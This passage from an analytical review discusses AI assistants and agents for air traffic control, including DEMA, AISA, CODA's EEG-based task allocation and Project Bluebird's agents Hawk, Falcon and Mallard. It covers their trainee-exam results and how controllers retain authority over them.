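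The participants then designed DEMA-3 themselves, around a long, dull task. Flights from an airport in Norway to Poland cross Sweden. They cannot take the direct route at first, and if they stay on their initial route too long, a restricted area forces them to detour east. To spare them the detour, a controller has to keep checking whether the direct route is clear of the area, for up to 30 minutes.

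With DEMA-3, she tells the assistant to watch the flight soon after take-off. The assistant repeatedly runs a tool that controllers already use to check routes against restricted areas. When the direct route is clear, the assistant notifies her in a window and displays the route in a second existing tool, which shows conflicts with other aircraft. She needs about ten seconds to check it. This replaces half an hour of repeated checks with two short exchanges, and she still decides whether the aircraft may turn.

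The controllers trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues suggest that the controllers were judging the two tools rather than DEMA itself, and that controllers will trust an assistant once they trust the tools it operates. Alternatively, they suggest, controllers may be more cautious about the conflict check because it served safety, while the restricted-area check served efficiency. Researchers could test these explanations by making the conflict tool more reliable, keeping the goal the same, and seeing whether controllers became willing to delegate the check.

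### How much a one-day workshop can show

The objections to DEMA-2 are stronger evidence than the approval of DEMA-1. If one experienced controller points out that a fourth aircraft can upset the plan, that is enough to establish a real difficulty. But two people calling an assistant workable after trying it shows only that they saw no serious obstacle that day. The study did not measure workload, lost separation or missed messages. The researchers treat DEMA-1 as a candidate for further testing, which seems about right.

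The evidence for DEMA-3 is even weaker, because the people who judged it had just designed it. The researchers built and played through a prototype during the same workshop. Controllers who weren't in the workshop might find that its windows appear at bad moments, or that they had forgotten about the flight by the time the direct route became available.

The study does not rule out an agent that resolves conflicts on a controller's behalf, because the participants had almost no time to learn how DEMA-2 behaved. With practice, they might have learned to predict it as they predict a colleague, but its designers would first have to make it behave consistently when other aircraft change their plans.

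### When silence counts as an answer

The timers deserve more attention than they received in the study. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues do not report how long the timers ran, what the default actions were or how often one took effect.

The controller's authority under a timer depends on what DEMA does if she doesn't respond before time runs out. If it does nothing, it still needs her consent to act, as at level 5 of the National Research Council's scale. If it goes ahead, she has only a veto, as at level 6. Both versions can use the same window and countdown, so a controller who works with several such tools could easily forget which rule applies.

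A controller's silence is also ambiguous, because she may agree, be undecided, be busy on the radio or be unaware of the message. A machine that treats silence as consent gains the most authority when she is busiest and knows least about what it is doing. If she remains responsible for every flight in the sector, she will have to answer for clearances she never saw.

Inaction is a safe default in some cases, such as DEMA-3, where the aircraft would simply stay on the longer route. With A and B, inaction would leave the conflict unsolved, and climbing B could recreate the conflict at level 370.

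A better default would still work if the controller has done something else in the meantime. If A is coming from the left, the agent could turn B slightly left to pass behind it. This solves the conflict if she leaves A alone and does no harm if she climbs A. But with the smallest turn that solves the original conflict, about 2.1 degrees, the aircraft would pass only 2.8 miles apart if she slowed A to 462 knots. The agent would need a larger margin, or it would have to check for new clearances just before acting, and that check would miss any clearance she had given by radio but not yet entered.

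The Reduced Autonomy Workspace treats frequent unanswered questions as a sign that something is wrong with the arrangement, which is a sensible rule for any timer. The controller also needs to see which defaults have taken effect, preferably on the aircraft's label, because otherwise her next clearance may be based on a level or heading that the agent has already changed.

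## What the machine knows about the controller's situation in AISA and CODA

The Linköping assistant was supposed to question the controller only when she had time to answer, but the group did not show how a machine could detect this. A machine also needs to detect which problems she has overlooked. Two European research projects worked on these tasks. AISA, which ended in November 2022, gave a machine a picture of the traffic detailed enough to reveal what a controller had missed. CODA, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, estimated how strained the controller was, partly from her brain signals, and moved flights to an agent when she seemed likely to need relief.

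### A picture of the traffic that a machine can reason about

AISA's coordinator, Tomislav Radišić, explains in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that most earlier work had automated single tasks such as conflict detection. AISA began with the situation awareness that these tasks depend on. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels: perceiving that two aircraft are at the same altitude, understanding that their routes cross, and projecting when and where they will lose separation.

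*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with three parts, which correspond roughly to these levels. The first is a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relationships between them, for example that a flight has a clearance to level 360 and leaves the sector at a certain point. The second is a reasoning engine, which applies rules that the team wrote from experts' knowledge of control procedures. The third is a set of learned modules that supply the predictions. According to CORDIS, these included a neural network that forecasts trajectories and a conflict detector that performed well but needed further research.

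The system uses all three parts to check aircraft A and B for a conflict. The graph supplies each aircraft's position, heading, altitude, speed and vertical rate. The conflict detector, trained on past traffic, estimates how close the two will come and when. A correct estimate would be 2.8 miles in ten and a quarter minutes. The system then filters out predictions of no interest to a controller, such as a passing distance of 25 miles, and keeps this one.

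Other checks need only facts and rules. To find out whether an aircraft will reach its exit level in time, the system divides the height still to climb by the time left to the exit point and compares the result with the present rate of climb. For example, an aircraft at level 330 has to leave the sector at level 370 and is 60 miles from the exit point, flying at 480 knots. It has seven and a half minutes to climb 4,000 feet, so it needs to climb at 533 feet a minute. If it is climbing at 500 feet a minute, it will arrive 250 feet too low.

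This rule assumes that the present rate will continue. For an aircraft in level flight the rate is zero, so the rule predicts that it will miss its exit level. The prediction is the same even if the controller intends to climb the aircraft in two minutes, because the graph contains her clearances but not her plans.

Writing rules for what controllers do without thinking is also harder than it looks. The published rule for checking that an aircraft is climbing towards its cleared level requires that it is not at that level, that it is higher than before and that its vertical rate is not zero. An aircraft that has climbed through its cleared level, an error controllers call a level bust, also meets all three conditions, so the system needs a further condition or another task to catch it.

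AISA automated 46 of the 57 en-route monitoring tasks it had identified, or 81%.

### How AISA compared the controllers with the machine

Twenty licensed controllers each worked through six exercises at Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for the airspace at Überlingen. They knew the sector but not the simulator, which lacked some of the warnings they had at work. Each controller did both the planner's job and the executive's.

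After a training run and an exercise with light traffic, the controllers handled four busier scenes of 19 to 32 aircraft each, in random order. Every scene contained a planned complication. In one, an aircraft went past its cleared level without coming into conflict with another aircraft, so no alarm in the simulator could detect it. In two others, the people playing the pilots ignored the controller's first instruction to change speed or descend. In the fourth, military areas opened and closed, which let the controller shorten some routes and forced her to change others.

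The researchers looked for lapses by the controllers and by the machine. They checked whether a controller passed aircraft to the next sector on time, reacted when pilots did not comply, marked arriving flights as hers, properly used the military areas and dealt with conflicts. She had 30 seconds to correct a pilot's deviation before it counted as a lapse, while the machine had to recognise the deviation immediately.

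Samardžić and colleagues report that the system could identify every lapse by the controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the machine's awareness is comparable to the controllers', but that much work remains before the two can be integrated.

The comparison favoured the machine in some respects. It used only nine of the 46 automated tasks, and the team prioritised those that could detect the chosen lapses. The team left out others partly because too many messages from the system would have made the assessment harder. Too many messages would also make a controller's work harder.

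The test also measured what controllers did, which is only indirect evidence of what they knew. A controller who sees that an aircraft is flying too fast may leave it for a minute while she separates three others. Her awareness has failed under the 30-second rule, although she may have set her priorities correctly.

The machine could detect that a flight was arriving, but it had no connection to the aircraft labels, so a person had to check whether the controller had marked the flight as hers. Without that information, a working assistant would remind her of flights she had already taken over.

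The team ran the system on recorded traffic, and *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness* (2022) leaves real-time operation to future work. The comparison therefore shows that a machine can find lapses in a recording, but not whether pointing them out at the time would help a controller work better. That depends on how often the machine would interrupt the controller unnecessarily.

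### From brain signals to a change of allocation

AISA's system inferred the controller's awareness from how she handled the traffic. CODA, short for Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, measured her physical state as well. It mainly used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The project could combine EEG with signals from the heart, skin, eyes and voice to estimate workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance.

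Earlier research had given some grounds for confidence in EEG. In a simulation described by Di Flumeri (2021), an EEG index of workload correlated with the participants' own ratings at 0.86 and with experts' ratings at 0.80. Both correlations are high, though one of 0.86 still leaves about a quarter of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The figures come from BrainSigns, a company that later took part in CODA.

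Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, explain how CODA turns such estimates into a decision. It rates the traffic, the controller's tasks and her mental state as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), once for the present and once for the near future. For mental state, a higher number means that she needs more support. Each pair of ratings gives a score, and the highest score counts:

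$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p, \qquad S = \max(S_T,\; S_L,\; S_M)$$

Here *X* stands for traffic (*T*), task load (*L*) or mental state (*M*), *c* for current and *p* for predicted. The weights *w* add up to 1. If *S* stays above a threshold for long enough, CODA moves to a more active mode. It moves back at a lower threshold, so that small fluctuations do not make it switch back and forth.

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
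|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns all the work |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take over a task or flight | Approves or refuses |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes it over and notifies her | Can veto the change or take the work back |

CODA may enter the strongest mode only if it has a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If an electrode comes loose at the busiest moment, CODA therefore becomes less active when she may need it most. The designers preferred this to acting on a bad reading.

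The formula is less strict than the accompanying description. Suppose the two weights are equal, traffic is medium now and expected to be high, task load is medium, and a reliable EEG reading shows no strain. The scores are 2.5, 2 and 1, so *S* is 2.5. If the threshold for the strongest mode is 2.5 or less, CODA can take work from a controller who is coping well, because the rule checks whether the reading is reliable, not whether it shows strain. In Veyrié and colleagues' example, by contrast, CODA enters this mode when traffic is heavy, task load is high and the controller shows signs of strain.

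The team also trained a decision tree to make the policy easier to inspect. Six ratings with three values each allow 729 combinations. The tree asks at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, which sorts the combinations into no more than 16 groups. The path through the tree provides a reason that CODA can display, such as heavy expected traffic. The team adjusted the policy using another 215 judgements about when automation should increase or decrease, collected from experienced controllers, project partners and students. What counts as overload therefore depends partly on the opinions of people who have never worked as controllers.

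### What four controllers in Madrid showed

CODA's final simulation took place in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that four controllers from the international federation of controllers' associations took part. They talked to simulated pilots by radio, and yellow circles on the screen marked the flights assigned to the agent. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, fell in another and came in two sudden bursts in the third. The controller had to approve each proposed transfer at the low setting, while at the high setting CODA transferred flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

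Teaming generally improved. Vigilance and situation awareness also improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts during traffic peaks. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the effort of learning the system and the need to monitor the agent's aircraft. However, an announcement by UPM, the technical university in Madrid where the test took place, lists workload among the improvements.

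The workload result is disappointing, because relieving peaks in workload was one of the main reasons for building CODA. It also supports Bainbridge's point that checking a machine takes effort. A controller who hands over five flights but keeps watching all of them makes fewer radio calls, but still has to follow the flights almost as closely as before.

Four people are too few to settle much. If CODA made no difference, all four would still improve on a given measure by chance one time in sixteen, and the project looked at many measures. It could also easily have missed a real reduction in workload. Bonelli's presentation gives no effect sizes.

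Bonelli also reports that a combined index of teaming, the "human machine performance envelope", strongly indicated how well the controller and agent worked together. This is partly true by definition, because the project defined good teaming as the combination of mental state, interaction and results that the index measures.

CODA predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well. Its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. Bonelli considers EEG reliable for measuring all four states as they occur, but allocating tasks before a peak depends on the predictions.

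The results also do not show how much of the benefit comes from the agent and how much from the brain signals. Controllers who hand over some flights might be less tired regardless of how the system decides when to take them. A useful test would compare CODA with a version that allocates flights by traffic and task load alone. Veyrié and colleagues want future trials to compare CODA with fixed levels of automation, which would show whether adapting helps, but not whether it requires EEG.

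### Who decides that the controller is overloaded

When the project began, the SESAR Joint Undertaking wrote that the assistant "would decide how to act", for example by increasing the level of automation, activating other tools or requesting a sector split. The later design gives the controller a say in every transfer, although in Proactive-Strong the controller can only veto it.

At first the controller had five seconds to use it. Two experienced controllers who reviewed the design in October 2024 said this was much too short. They said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and they wanted to be able to reclaim a task until CODA started it. The team adopted both points as requirements.

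A longer countdown would still leave the problem of DEMA's timers, because in this mode CODA takes over work just when it predicts that the controller will be too busy to object. Asking for approval in advance would be safer. During a lull, she could tell CODA which kinds of flight it may take if traffic passes a certain level, so she wouldn't have only a few seconds to object at the peak.

She may also have good reasons to refuse that none of the measurements show. Veyrié and colleagues mention a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep her options open, or who foresees a problem between two aircraft that is not yet a formal conflict. CODA has more information about her condition than AISA's system did, but it cannot detect her plans either.

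### When relief disturbs the picture

A transfer changes what the controller has to remember. She may have planned a climb around a flight that the agent now controls, and when she takes the flight back, she has to find out what the agent has done with it. If the allocation follows the traffic, both transfers come at inconvenient times, because flights go to the agent just before a peak and return to her as she recovers from it.

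Controllers' situation awareness improved in the Madrid trial, which is some evidence against this worry. But they had agreed to try the system and knew that it would move flights around. A harder test would be to pause the traffic soon after a transfer and ask the controllers where the transferred aircraft were going and what clearances they had.

CODA's designers tried to limit the disruption by setting a minimum time between changes of mode and displaying who has each flight. The controllers who reviewed the design wanted five or six minutes' notice of a change, because changes affect their strategy over about that period, and said that three minutes became uncomfortable. They also asked for a symbol next to any value that CODA had altered, preferably on the radar screen.

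Choosing the right flights also helps. Bonelli's example is an aircraft that crosses the sector without affecting any other. Veyrié and colleagues describe a more restrictive design that leaves all separation to the controller. CODA may handle routine work such as a change of transponder code, but it may not take over a flight with a known or suspected conflict. The Madrid prototype allocated whole flights, so its results do not directly test the more restrictive design.

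Even the stricter rule doesn't cover conflicts that arise after a transfer. Suppose CODA takes over routine work on B while B has no conflict, and A then gets a direct route that brings it into conflict with B at level 360. The controller has to solve the conflict, but she is less familiar with B because she has paid it less attention since the transfer. If CODA took over because she was overloaded, she may still be overloaded when the conflict arises.

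### Objections to measuring controllers' brains

The most basic objection is that the machine may misinterpret the signals. Veyrié and colleagues concede that heart rate and similar measures respond to many things besides mental state, that studies disagree about some effects and that others appear only after a delay. This fits poorly with Bonelli's statement that EEG measured all the states reliably. Veyrié and colleagues respond by treating the estimate as optional and barring the strongest mode when confidence in it is low. That protects against readings the system recognises as poor, but the system could still misinterpret a clear one.

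Controllers in the workshops asked how a machine could infer fatigue at all. They did not want constant feedback on their mental state, and said a simple fatigue warning, with details on request, was enough. The designers agreed, partly because such feedback could lead controllers to monitor themselves instead of the traffic.

A record of fatigue and stress could also affect how managers judge a controller's fitness for work, assign her shifts or assess her part in an incident. Veyrié and colleagues state that the index is not a medical finding or a verdict on fitness for duty, and Bonelli notes that any way of allocating work has to take ethics and liability into account. These statements express the designers' intentions, but they do not settle who may see the data, how long an employer may keep them or whether an investigator could demand them after an accident.

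In the workshops, controllers also suggested that CODA alert the supervisor when someone was overloaded or exhausted, and the team included this in its requirements. The proposal is reasonable, since a supervisor can send a colleague to help or split the sector. But it makes the problem worse, because a controller who knows that CODA may alert her supervisor has a reason to object to wearing the electrodes.

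In principle she could decline the electrodes, because CODA also works from traffic and tasks alone. It would then never take over work without her approval, which some controllers might consider an advantage. But she would be free to choose only if her employer did not penalise her for declining and the sector was manageable without the strongest mode. If managers had already raised the number of flights per controller because they expected CODA to absorb the peaks, declining would mean working the same traffic with less help.

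Monitoring would continue without the brain signals, since AISA's system needs no electrodes to list every late transfer and every deviation that a controller failed to correct within 30 seconds. Samardžić and colleagues stress that they were not rating the controllers in their experiment. But an employer could use the same list to rate controllers, and might find a count of missed transfers easier to act on than an EEG trace.

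## Project Bluebird and agents that propose clearances to British controllers

Researchers on Project Bluebird had instructors grade agents on the exams that trainee controllers take, to find out whether the agents could cope with traffic. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control company), the Alan Turing Institute (a national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. NATS, which shares the cost with the government's research funding body, says more than 40 experts work on it. In an early description of the project, NATS said that an AI system would for the first time run part of the airspace alongside controllers in live trials. In the tests published so far, the agents have controlled only simulated aircraft.

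### A simulation in which aircraft are hard to predict

A digital twin is a simulation that uses data from a real system to reproduce its behaviour. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin that Bluebird's researchers built for the London Area Control Centre. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including the clearances controllers gave. The user picks one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin starts to simulate its movements.

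The twin is probabilistic, so the same clearance does not always produce the same flight. Eurocontrol's standard performance model calculates a single climb or descent profile from an aircraft's type and settings. The twin varies the speed, thrust and drag in that model according to patterns learned from recorded flights, so one Boeing 737 may descend faster than another. It also gives agents a wind forecast but not the "true" wind in which the aircraft fly.

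The twin can also calculate the most likely flight path. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of 2019, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. If an error of that size lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would still be off by more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum. An agent therefore cannot rely on a predicted descent alone to keep two aircraft apart.

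Controllers can watch an agent on a display similar to their own, take over individual aircraft or run a neighbouring sector. The technology has also been used without an agent. NATS (2026) reports that a platform based on it helped to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

### How four agents choose a clearance

By January 2026, researchers had used the twin to develop five agents that Pepper and colleagues call mature. Published papers describe the following four approaches in some detail, although two of these agents are still at an early stage.

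| Agent | How it chooses a clearance | How far it plans | Taken the trainee exams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Follows rules drawn from experts | The next clearance | Twice |
| Falcon | Optimises the routes and levels of several aircraft together | The whole path through the sector | Once |
| Mallard | Tries experts' strategies in order and simulates each one | Up to an hour | Not yet |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Uses a neural network trained by trial and error | No explicit plan | Not yet |

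The reinforcement-learning agent is the only one of the four that learned its behaviour. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained it in an artificial sector with one or two aircraft. At each step, it could turn an aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. (A separate version changed levels.) This small set of choices speeds up training, but no controller would give a pilot seven consecutive 10-degree turn instructions.

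The team solved this in two stages. During training, the agent lost points for giving instructions less than a minute apart, but lost the fewest when they came in quick succession, so it learned to make its turns in bursts. Afterwards, a separate program queried the network repeatedly with the simulation paused and combined each burst into one instruction, so seven small turns became "turn right 70 degrees". In route-following exercises with two aircraft, the average number of instructions fell from 113 to 14.5 with the penalty, and to 7.2 with the bursts combined.

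Keeping the two aircraft apart was harder. The agent lost separation in only one of 100 exercises, compared with nine for a version trained on a larger set of turns. But the agent gave an average of 81 instructions per exercise. If an exercise lasted its full 30 minutes, that is one instruction every 22 seconds for only two aircraft. This rate would be unworkable over the radio in a busy sector.

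Hawk's behaviour is based on training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. One set of its rules deals with safety, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising levels sooner (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). In one exercise, Hawk turned two aircraft slightly apart so that they could safely swap levels. It does not plan beyond its next clearance (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*).

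Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels. Its optimiser generates many variations of a plan and concentrates the search around the better ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for its most efficient path. It then identifies the aircraft that this path affects, and the aircraft that those affect in turn, and optimises all their plans together.

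### How Mallard searches for a safe plan

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that combines experts' strategies with simulation. It is designed for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 miles to either side of its centreline. Mallard chooses a lane, a level and sometimes a speed, instead of choosing among dozens of headings.

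When two aircraft approach head-on along the same route, Mallard can use the first strategy on its list, which moves each aircraft into the lane on its own left. The lanes are 7 miles apart, so at least 5 miles remain between the aircraft if each stays within 1 mile of its lane, as the navigation standard is supposed to ensure. If Mallard controlled only one aircraft and a human controller did not move the other, the two would pass about 3.5 miles apart, which is too close. The strategy would therefore work in a mixed conflict only if the controller moved her own aircraft as well.

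The planning cycle works as follows:

1. Mallard gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. It includes flights due to enter within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates the sector up to an hour ahead with different winds and delays in pilots' responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which radio contact fails and aircraft continue on their last clearances.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their tracks and their relative speeds. These features give 36 classes, each with a ranked list of strategies.
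4. It finds the action in each plan that causes the conflict, replaces it with the first suitable strategy and leaves the rest of the plan alone.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If any conflict remains, it repeats the process for the earliest one. If it cannot solve that conflict, it undoes its last change and tries the next strategy.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft and gives each clearance when a stated condition is met, for example when two aircraft are more than 5 miles apart.

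Suppose Mallard controls both A and B, and its first candidate strategy is to descend B to level 350. The new simulation shows a third aircraft in the way at that level, so Mallard tries to move that aircraft. If no strategy for doing so works, it puts B back at 360 and tries a climb to 370. To keep the search from looping, once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right to solve a conflict, it may not move that aircraft to the left until the conflict has passed.

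The search can make at most three changes in a row. With five strategies for each conflict, this means up to 156 simulations, including the original plan. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so one simulated hour takes 72 seconds. Mallard is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, so it would need a much faster simulation even when the first strategy succeeds. The twin has simpler and faster ways to predict flights, and Kent and colleagues suggest testing several strategies at once, but they do not report how long the search takes.

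The limit of three also applies to unrelated conflicts. If the first simulation found four separate conflicts that each needed its own solution, the published search could not find a complete plan. This would be less of a problem if Mallard solved conflicts as they appeared and kept its earlier solutions. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and say that it could be raised, though this would allow many more simulations.

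If the search fails, Mallard sends the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. The researchers count this as a failure in their tests. The situation resembles the one Bainbridge warned about, because the agent changes the traffic and then leaves the controller with a problem it could not solve.

### One display for intentions and another for reasons

During operations, Mallard's minimal display would show where each aircraft is going and where its next clearance is due. It would also show conflicts and suggested solutions, along with clearances ready for the controller to review and send. A detailed display would show how Mallard arrived at these solutions and clearances. The controller could select an aircraft to see the sequence of conditions and actions in its plan, or move along a timeline to see how Mallard classified each conflict, which strategy it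 chose and what it changed.

Kent and colleagues intend the detailed display mainly for training and reviewing exercises, but a controller could also open it during operations to check a particular decision. This division makes sense because explanations had no significant overall effect in MAHALO and controllers often have little time to read. Mallard's explanations record the steps it actually took, so they should be more faithful than those of TAPAS's decision tree, which only imitated a neural network.

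The minimal display would have helped with A and B, because the controller could see that the agent was about to climb B. It would not have shown the agent that she was about to climb A. Mallard simulates uncertain winds, slow pilots and radio failure, but the published design does not include a second person who gives clearances to the same traffic.

Both displays are prototypes that the team has not yet tested with controllers. The team has shown working controllers and instructors Mallard's strategies and some example conflicts, and they found the reasoning broadly familiar. Early tests on a few training exercises also went well, but Kent and colleagues do not report numerical results.

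### Hawk and Falcon take the trainee exams

Trainees at NATS spend five months on a basic course in en-route control. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exams on exercises they have not seen. Over a year of workshops, researchers, controllers and instructors adapted this course for agents. The twin reproduced aircraft positions in the exam exercises to within about a quarter of a mile on average, so the agents faced nearly the same conflicts as trainees.

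Each agent took three 30-minute exams while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A separate assessor then read the reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory overall. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The exams took place in January and August 2025, and Carvell and colleagues published the results in January 2026.

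| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In these exams, coordination mainly meant that aircraft left the sector at the agreed level. Falcon's aircraft always did so because its optimiser treats the exit conditions as a requirement. Hawk missed three exit levels in January. Its developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

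Both agents failed on safety even though the assessor's comments record no loss of separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if nobody gives another instruction. Suppose aircraft B at level 330 wants to climb to 380 while aircraft A crosses its path at 360. A controller might expect A to be well clear by the time B reaches 360, but if B climbs faster than expected and the radio fails, the two could meet. The safe method is to clear B only to 350 until A has passed. In one assessment of Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance.

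A simulation that only counts losses of separation would have missed these faults. Mallard's radio-failure scenario should catch many of them before Mallard gives a clearance, but only a full assessment would show whether it does.

The grades seem fairly reliable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some controlled by trainees and others by agents. The average correlation between their grades was 0.59, far above what chance would produce, and they agreed about as closely on agents as on trainees. That agreement is still only moderate, so a difference of one grade in a single run does not mean much.

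Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones in both rounds. Between the rounds, its developers read detailed reports on its mistakes. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of its improvement carries over to other traffic.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation companies, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gave another reason for the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. Cannon did not name the agent, but it was presumably Falcon, since Hawk never plans beyond its next clearance. He considered the agent's design sound and blamed a lack of processing power. More computing power might improve its planning, but a longer plan will not ensure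 separation unless the agent also allows for aircraft that do not behave as predicted.

### Controllers watch the agents work

Procter and colleagues studied whether controllers could understand what Hawk and Falcon were doing. The controllers watched the agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. When they selected an aircraft, coloured circles marked the other flights that had influenced the agent's decision. Magenta lines also showed Falcon's plans. For both agents, a list of recent clearances appeared in the corner of the screen. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not report how many controllers took part.

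The circles helped the controllers find Hawk's mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft gained one mile every five minutes, and the controllers said the slower one had never been relevant. In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings when it could already have returned to its own route. The controllers could not work out why and called it "over controlling".

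Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to interpret, because one decision could involve many other flights. The controllers saw advantages in both agents' displays.

Understanding an agent did not necessarily make the controllers trust it. They became more negative about it when they saw it repeatedly fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft. According to Procter and colleagues, controllers may distrust a safe, easy-to-follow agent if its work falls short of their professional standards. This supports the point that acceptance is a poor test of an explanation, since a good display gave these controllers sound reasons to think less of the agent.

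However, the study did not count the mistakes the controllers missed. The controllers also had no traffic of their own to handle. A controller talking to ten pilots may not have time to notice that an agent has circled the wrong aircraft.

### How controllers decide whom and what to trust

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) studied trust by observing work in two British operations rooms and interviewing controllers. They do not give the number of participants. British controllers work in teams called watches, which share the same shifts, so they get to know each other's habits. They leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know well, and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster, but work more formally and make their intentions explicit with a newly qualified one. Controllers have a basic level of trust in anyone who has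 passed the training and licensing system, and experience then raises or lowers it.

Controllers treat their tools in a similar way. They learn when a conflict detection tool is likely to be wrong, check its output against other sources and never rely on it alone.

Controllers could give an agent that passed the trainee exams the same basic trust they give a new colleague. Further trust would have to come from working with it, which is harder with software because its behaviour can change overnight. Between January and August 2025, Hawk's developers changed how early it acted on conflicts. A controller who had learned to work with the January version would have had to relearn some of its behaviour.

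Colleagues on a watch also adapt to each other, noticing when someone is busy and changing how they work to help. Procter and Rouncefield argue that an agent's display should help controllers judge how far to trust the agent at any moment, so that the controllers do not have to do all the adapting.

### Should the agent control or recommend?

Procter and Rouncefield name two possible uses for an agent. The agent could control the sector, with the controller intervening when she considers an action inappropriate, or the controller could control the sector and accept or reject clearances the agent recommends. They say the details of deployment remain unspecified.

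If the agent controls the sector, it can keep working when the controller is busy, so this is the more promising way to handle additional traffic. But the controller then becomes a monitor and loses skill, as Bainbridge described. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their licence for a sector, and the regulator would have to decide whether hours spent supervising an agent count towards that minimum.

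If the agent only recommends clearances, the controller keeps practising and no clearance is issued without her consent. But she still has to consider every clearance, so she may not be able to handle many more flights. A recommendation can also go out of date. Suppose the agent proposes to climb B to level 370 and the message stays on her screen while she deals with another call. She then clears A to 370 by radio, forgets why the message was there and accepts it. A and B are in conflict again, although the same person gave both clearances. The system should withdraw the recommendation as soon as she clears A, but it can do so only if it has a record of that clearance. The first use carries the same risk whenever she intervenes by radio.

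The exam results are a stronger argument against letting the agent run a sector under supervision than against letting it advise a controller. An agent that does not reliably ensure separation should not run a sector, even with a supervisor. A controller can reject the agent's advice, but its faults are hard to notice because the aircraft usually stay apart. If she accepted a climb straight to 380 because the predicted passing distance looked comfortable, she would be repeating the agent's mistake.

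### The live shadow trial planned for 2026

The project's final test was supposed to use live traffic. Karp and Iannotta described the plan in *Aerospace America* before the exam results appeared. An agent would receive real-time data on aircraft over Britain and send its instructions to their digital copies in the twin. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty at the London centre in Swanwick. The data would flow only one way, so no instruction from the agent could reach a real aircraft.

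It is unclear whether the trial has taken place. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described it as an aim and said the twin's ability to handle live data was under development. But Pepper and colleagues, writing at the same time, described a live feed as already available. No results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

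Such a trial would test agents on ordinary traffic, with real weather, delays and unusual requests, but the comparison with the controller would become less direct over time. If the controller climbs aircraft A and the agent slows aircraft B, the real and simulated aircraft soon follow different paths. Later conflicts will then differ, so the agent and the controller will no longer be solving the same problems. Researchers could restart the simulation from the real traffic every few minutes, but they would then learn little about how the agent handles the consequences of its own decisions.

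### What the exams leave out about working together

Both the exams and the shadow trial test an agent that controls a sector alone. The basic course assesses six skills, but the version for agents leaves out two, communication and human factors. It also leaves out or simplifies much of the work with neighbouring controllers. The agents did not have to negotiate a solution with another sector or ask before handing over an aircraft on an assigned heading. The twin updated the flight strips, which record clearances, for them.

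Carvell and colleagues had good reason to begin with the core task of controlling traffic, and they plan to work out what human factors should mean for a machine. They also argue that holding agents to human standards lays a foundation for teamwork, which is partly right. A controller can predict an agent more easily if it uses the methods she learned in training, and in the assessments Hawk's techniques were more recognisable than Falcon's.

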